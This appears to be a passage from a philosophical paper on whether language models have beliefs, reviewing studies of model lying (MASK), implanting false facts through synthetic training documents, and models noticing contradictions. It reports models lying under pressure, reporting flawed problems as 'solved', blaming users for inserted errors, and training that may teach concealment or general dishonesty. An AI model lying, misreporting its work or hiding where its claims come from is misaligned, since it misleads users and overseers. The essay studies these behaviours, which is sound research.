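Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, had to establish what models believed before they could tell whether the models lied. They asked each model about a plain fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the matter had a yes-or-no answer. Another language model judged which side each answer supported. If the answers agreed, Ren and colleagues counted the model as having the belief; otherwise, they recorded "no belief".

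Larger models passed this check more often. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that it makes sense to study beliefs in language models. But the pass rate also depends on how strongly a model favours one side. A model that answered five yes-or-no questions at random would support the same side every time in about 6 per cent of cases (2 × (1/2)⁵). A model that favoured one side with a probability of 0.9 on each question would pass 59 per cent of the time. So larger models might pass more often because they favour one side more reliably, without comparing their answers.

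The benchmark's check treats consistency as a requirement for having a belief. A model with two contradictory beliefs would count as having none, so the benchmark could never discover inconsistent beliefs. This is a sensible precaution when the aim is to identify lies, because it would be unfair to accuse a model of contradicting a belief it may not have. As a general account of belief, it is too strict, because it would imply that some of the people who gave Sommer and Lombrozo inconsistent answers about whales had no beliefs on the subject.

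Once Ren and colleagues had identified a model's belief, they gave the model a reason to deny it, for instance by asking for a misleading press statement. The ten models whose rates they list lied in 27 to 63 per cent of the examples. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, they tried to remove the pressure and asked the model whether it had just lied. Its answers matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases, so it could often identify its own false statements. But these were conflicts between what it said and what it apparently believed, like that of a patient who hides his delusion from a doctor. They do not show that GPT-4o noticed a conflict between two beliefs.

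*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models accept what follows from their other answers, using a set of questions called Leap-of-Thought. A model might have to say whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. When a model said yes to the first two, it also said yes to the third between 72.6 and 88.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Claude Instant 1.2 had the highest score and GPT-4 scored 84.7 per cent, but there was no clear trend across the 14 models.

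All of those models are now out of date, and Ward and colleagues discarded 593 of the 1,289 question sets as flawed, including one that labelled "A flower is a plant" as never true. Models that got more facts right also tended to be more coherent, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a model could score well by getting each fact right separately, just as someone who looked up all three answers in an encyclopaedia would be consistent without seeing how they were connected.

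### Separate stores of information

When a model contradicts itself in different contexts, it may have stored the same information more than once. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, show that small models can store information this way. They trained models on ordinary English text written in several artificial codes, each of which used a different number for a word such as "apple". Learning that the codes were equivalent would have been much more efficient, but the models usually learned each one as a separate subject. With eight codes, one small model needed five times as much training to reach the same accuracy as a model with a single code.

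Howe and Wingate then included passages that gave the same text in two codes. The models quickly learned to translate, but in most versions of the experiment this did not lead them to use what they had learned in one code when working in the other. It did help when there were eight codes and enough translated text. Lewis merged his two maps of Princeton as soon as he compared them, whereas these models could match the codes almost perfectly and still store what they had learned in each one separately.

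The largest of these models had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and real languages offer more clues to how they correspond than artificial codes do. Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which leading models often could not recall a fact in one language when it appeared only in another language's Wikipedia. This fits the idea of separate stores, but a model that cannot recall a fact has not contradicted it.

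### Facts implanted by training

Researchers usually do not know why a model gives the answers it does, because they did not choose what it learned about the subject. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by implanting false claims themselves. For each claim, they had a language model generate 40,000 documents written as if it were true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in the prompt and altering the model's internal settings directly.

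Slocum and colleagues tested whether false claims introduced to a model affected its answers on tasks that depended on them indirectly. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models trained on documents containing the claims generally gave answers that fitted them, though less so when a claim was absurd. Prompting also worked well on these tasks. Altering the model directly often changed one answer without changing others that depended on it.

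The trained-in claims therefore had the kind of downstream effects that Wilkinson requires of a belief. In this respect, they were more like the conviction that the mad scientist implants in Wilkinson's example than like a circumscribed delusion.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue with each one for four turns and point out contradictions that the false claim caused. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some of these tried to persuade the second model by citing details from the invented documents. The researchers also implanted claims in a different model and found that making it reason for longer before answering had almost no effect. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F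 was common advice and still settled on 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues count this firmness as a sign of genuine belief. But psychiatrists treat firmness despite contrary evidence as a mark of delusion, and Helton would say that a state the model was *unable* to revise was not a belief. The models may also have been fairly reasonable, since a reader of 40,000 documents that agree about cakes should give little weight to a single critic. A better test would vary the quality of the objections, because a model that responds to evidence should give way more often to good arguments than to bad ones, while a merely deferential model would give way to both.

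One model gave conflicting answers about gravity. It had learned from its training documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, but gravity actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a passage that stated it. The model may have stored both laws and used them in different contexts. It may also have been playing a critic who expects to find mistakes, or it may have believed neither law. Researchers could learn more by showing it both answers in one conversation.

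Evidence from inside the models was also inconclusive. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements, and it usually classified claims implanted by training as true. But it did the same for prompted claims, which the models then abandoned under pressure, so passing the probe evidently does not guarantee that a claim will survive a challenge. A stricter probe could distinguish most of the implanted claims from ordinary facts, except for the most plausible ones. This may not show disbelief, however, because the invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have detected that difference.

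### When the measures disagree

Training can also change the answers a model writes without changing what it appears to believe. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards, the model gave wrong answers when answering in its own words. But when given a choice between a wrong answer and the right one, it still assigned the right one a higher probability.

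They next implanted false versions of 12 facts from recent news in two ways. One set of training examples came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Judging by a truth probe, the story-based examples displaced the original facts more thoroughly.

This difference affected how the models behaved on other subjects. When a model asserted the falsehood but its activations still favoured the truth, it gave more harmful or otherwise worrying answers to unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the internal inconsistency causes this. If so, a model's conflicts do more harm than those between a novel and the facts. A simpler explanation is that training a model to say what it represents as false may teach it to be dishonest in general, even if nothing in it detects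 a conflict. In fact, when the researchers trained models on wrong answers, activations associated with dishonesty were among those that increased most.

A model in this condition looks a little like the patient in Currie's metacognitive account, who insists his wife is an impostor while believing she is not. But the patient also believes that he believes she is an impostor, and the experiment gives no reason to think the model has any beliefs about its own beliefs.

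Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to create a single model that would treat any claim placed in a special part of its prompt as something it knew, rather than merely play along. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims and tested it on new ones. They counted a success when the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 claims.

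Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model whether it was sure and then say that authoritative sources disagreed. The model backed down on these claims more often than models did on claims that researchers had trained in one at a time. Yet its activations showed little sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false claim in its prompt. When the trained model dealt with these claims, they appeared about as rarely as when it dealt with true facts. So perhaps the model did take the claim to be true and then deferred to the user, as people also do.

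In a further round of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised its success rate on several tests, but they warn that the training also makes the rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to conceal the source. Similarly, if a developer rewarded a chatbot for giving consistent answers, the chatbot would contradict itself less, but its consistency would be weaker evidence that it had beliefs.

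### Noticing a contradiction

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice contradictions. They gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that were impossible to solve as stated, along with solvable versions of each. In one problem, heavy loads should lift the left end of a beam by 3.49 millimetres, but a gauge shows it has moved down by 2.84. Nobody warned the models that anything might be wrong. The models had to end each reply by reporting the problem as "solved" or "cannot solve".

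Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 out of 90, although they described the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, they solved a corrected version of the problem, often by ignoring the gauge, and reported it as "solved". Some older models did not identify the flaw. In 14 of the 30 problems, one of these models, Sonnet 5, ran the check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

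The newer models dealt with the contradiction by setting aside a faulty reading, which is a sensible way to restore consistency, though the word "solved" alone does not show this. When Yang and Wang retested four models with the option "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. Three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones. A model can therefore appear to ignore a contradiction because of the answers it is allowed to give. These results do not show that the models keep their own beliefs consistent, because the contradictions were in the problems and not among the models' own answers.

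A model can also call consistent claims inconsistent. Suppose Ann says that Bob is lying, and Bob says that they are both lying. These claims are consistent, since Ann could be telling the truth and Bob lying, but they sound paradoxical. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models called circular but consistent systems of claims inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than comparable systems without the circularity. So a model that calls a set of claims inconsistent may be reacting to how puzzling they look.

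The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to testing how models respond to faults in their own answers. While a model is answering a question, the researchers secretly replace every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, then let it continue. One model, asked how many days there are in a week, found "rowboat" in its answer, apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!" Another found "doormat" in an answer about the alphabet and blamed a typing mistake by the user. Both noticed the error and tried to correct it, but gave a false account of how it had got there, much as patients sometimes invent explanations to protect a delusion. However, a stray word is much easier to spot than a conflict between two beliefs, and a model can correct it without changing its mind about anything.

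Researchers could adapt Sommer and Lombrozo's experiment to test this more directly. They would ask a model related questions in separate conversations, then show it all its answers together and give it the option of changing any. To measure how readily the model defers, they would also need to include consistent sets of answers and sometimes falsely claim that these conflicted. If the model changed only the answers that really conflicted, and then relied on the new answers in later tasks, that would be good evidence of revision. If it agreed that two answers contradicted each other but kept using both, it would be doing what Currie and Ravenscroft thought no believer was entitled to do.
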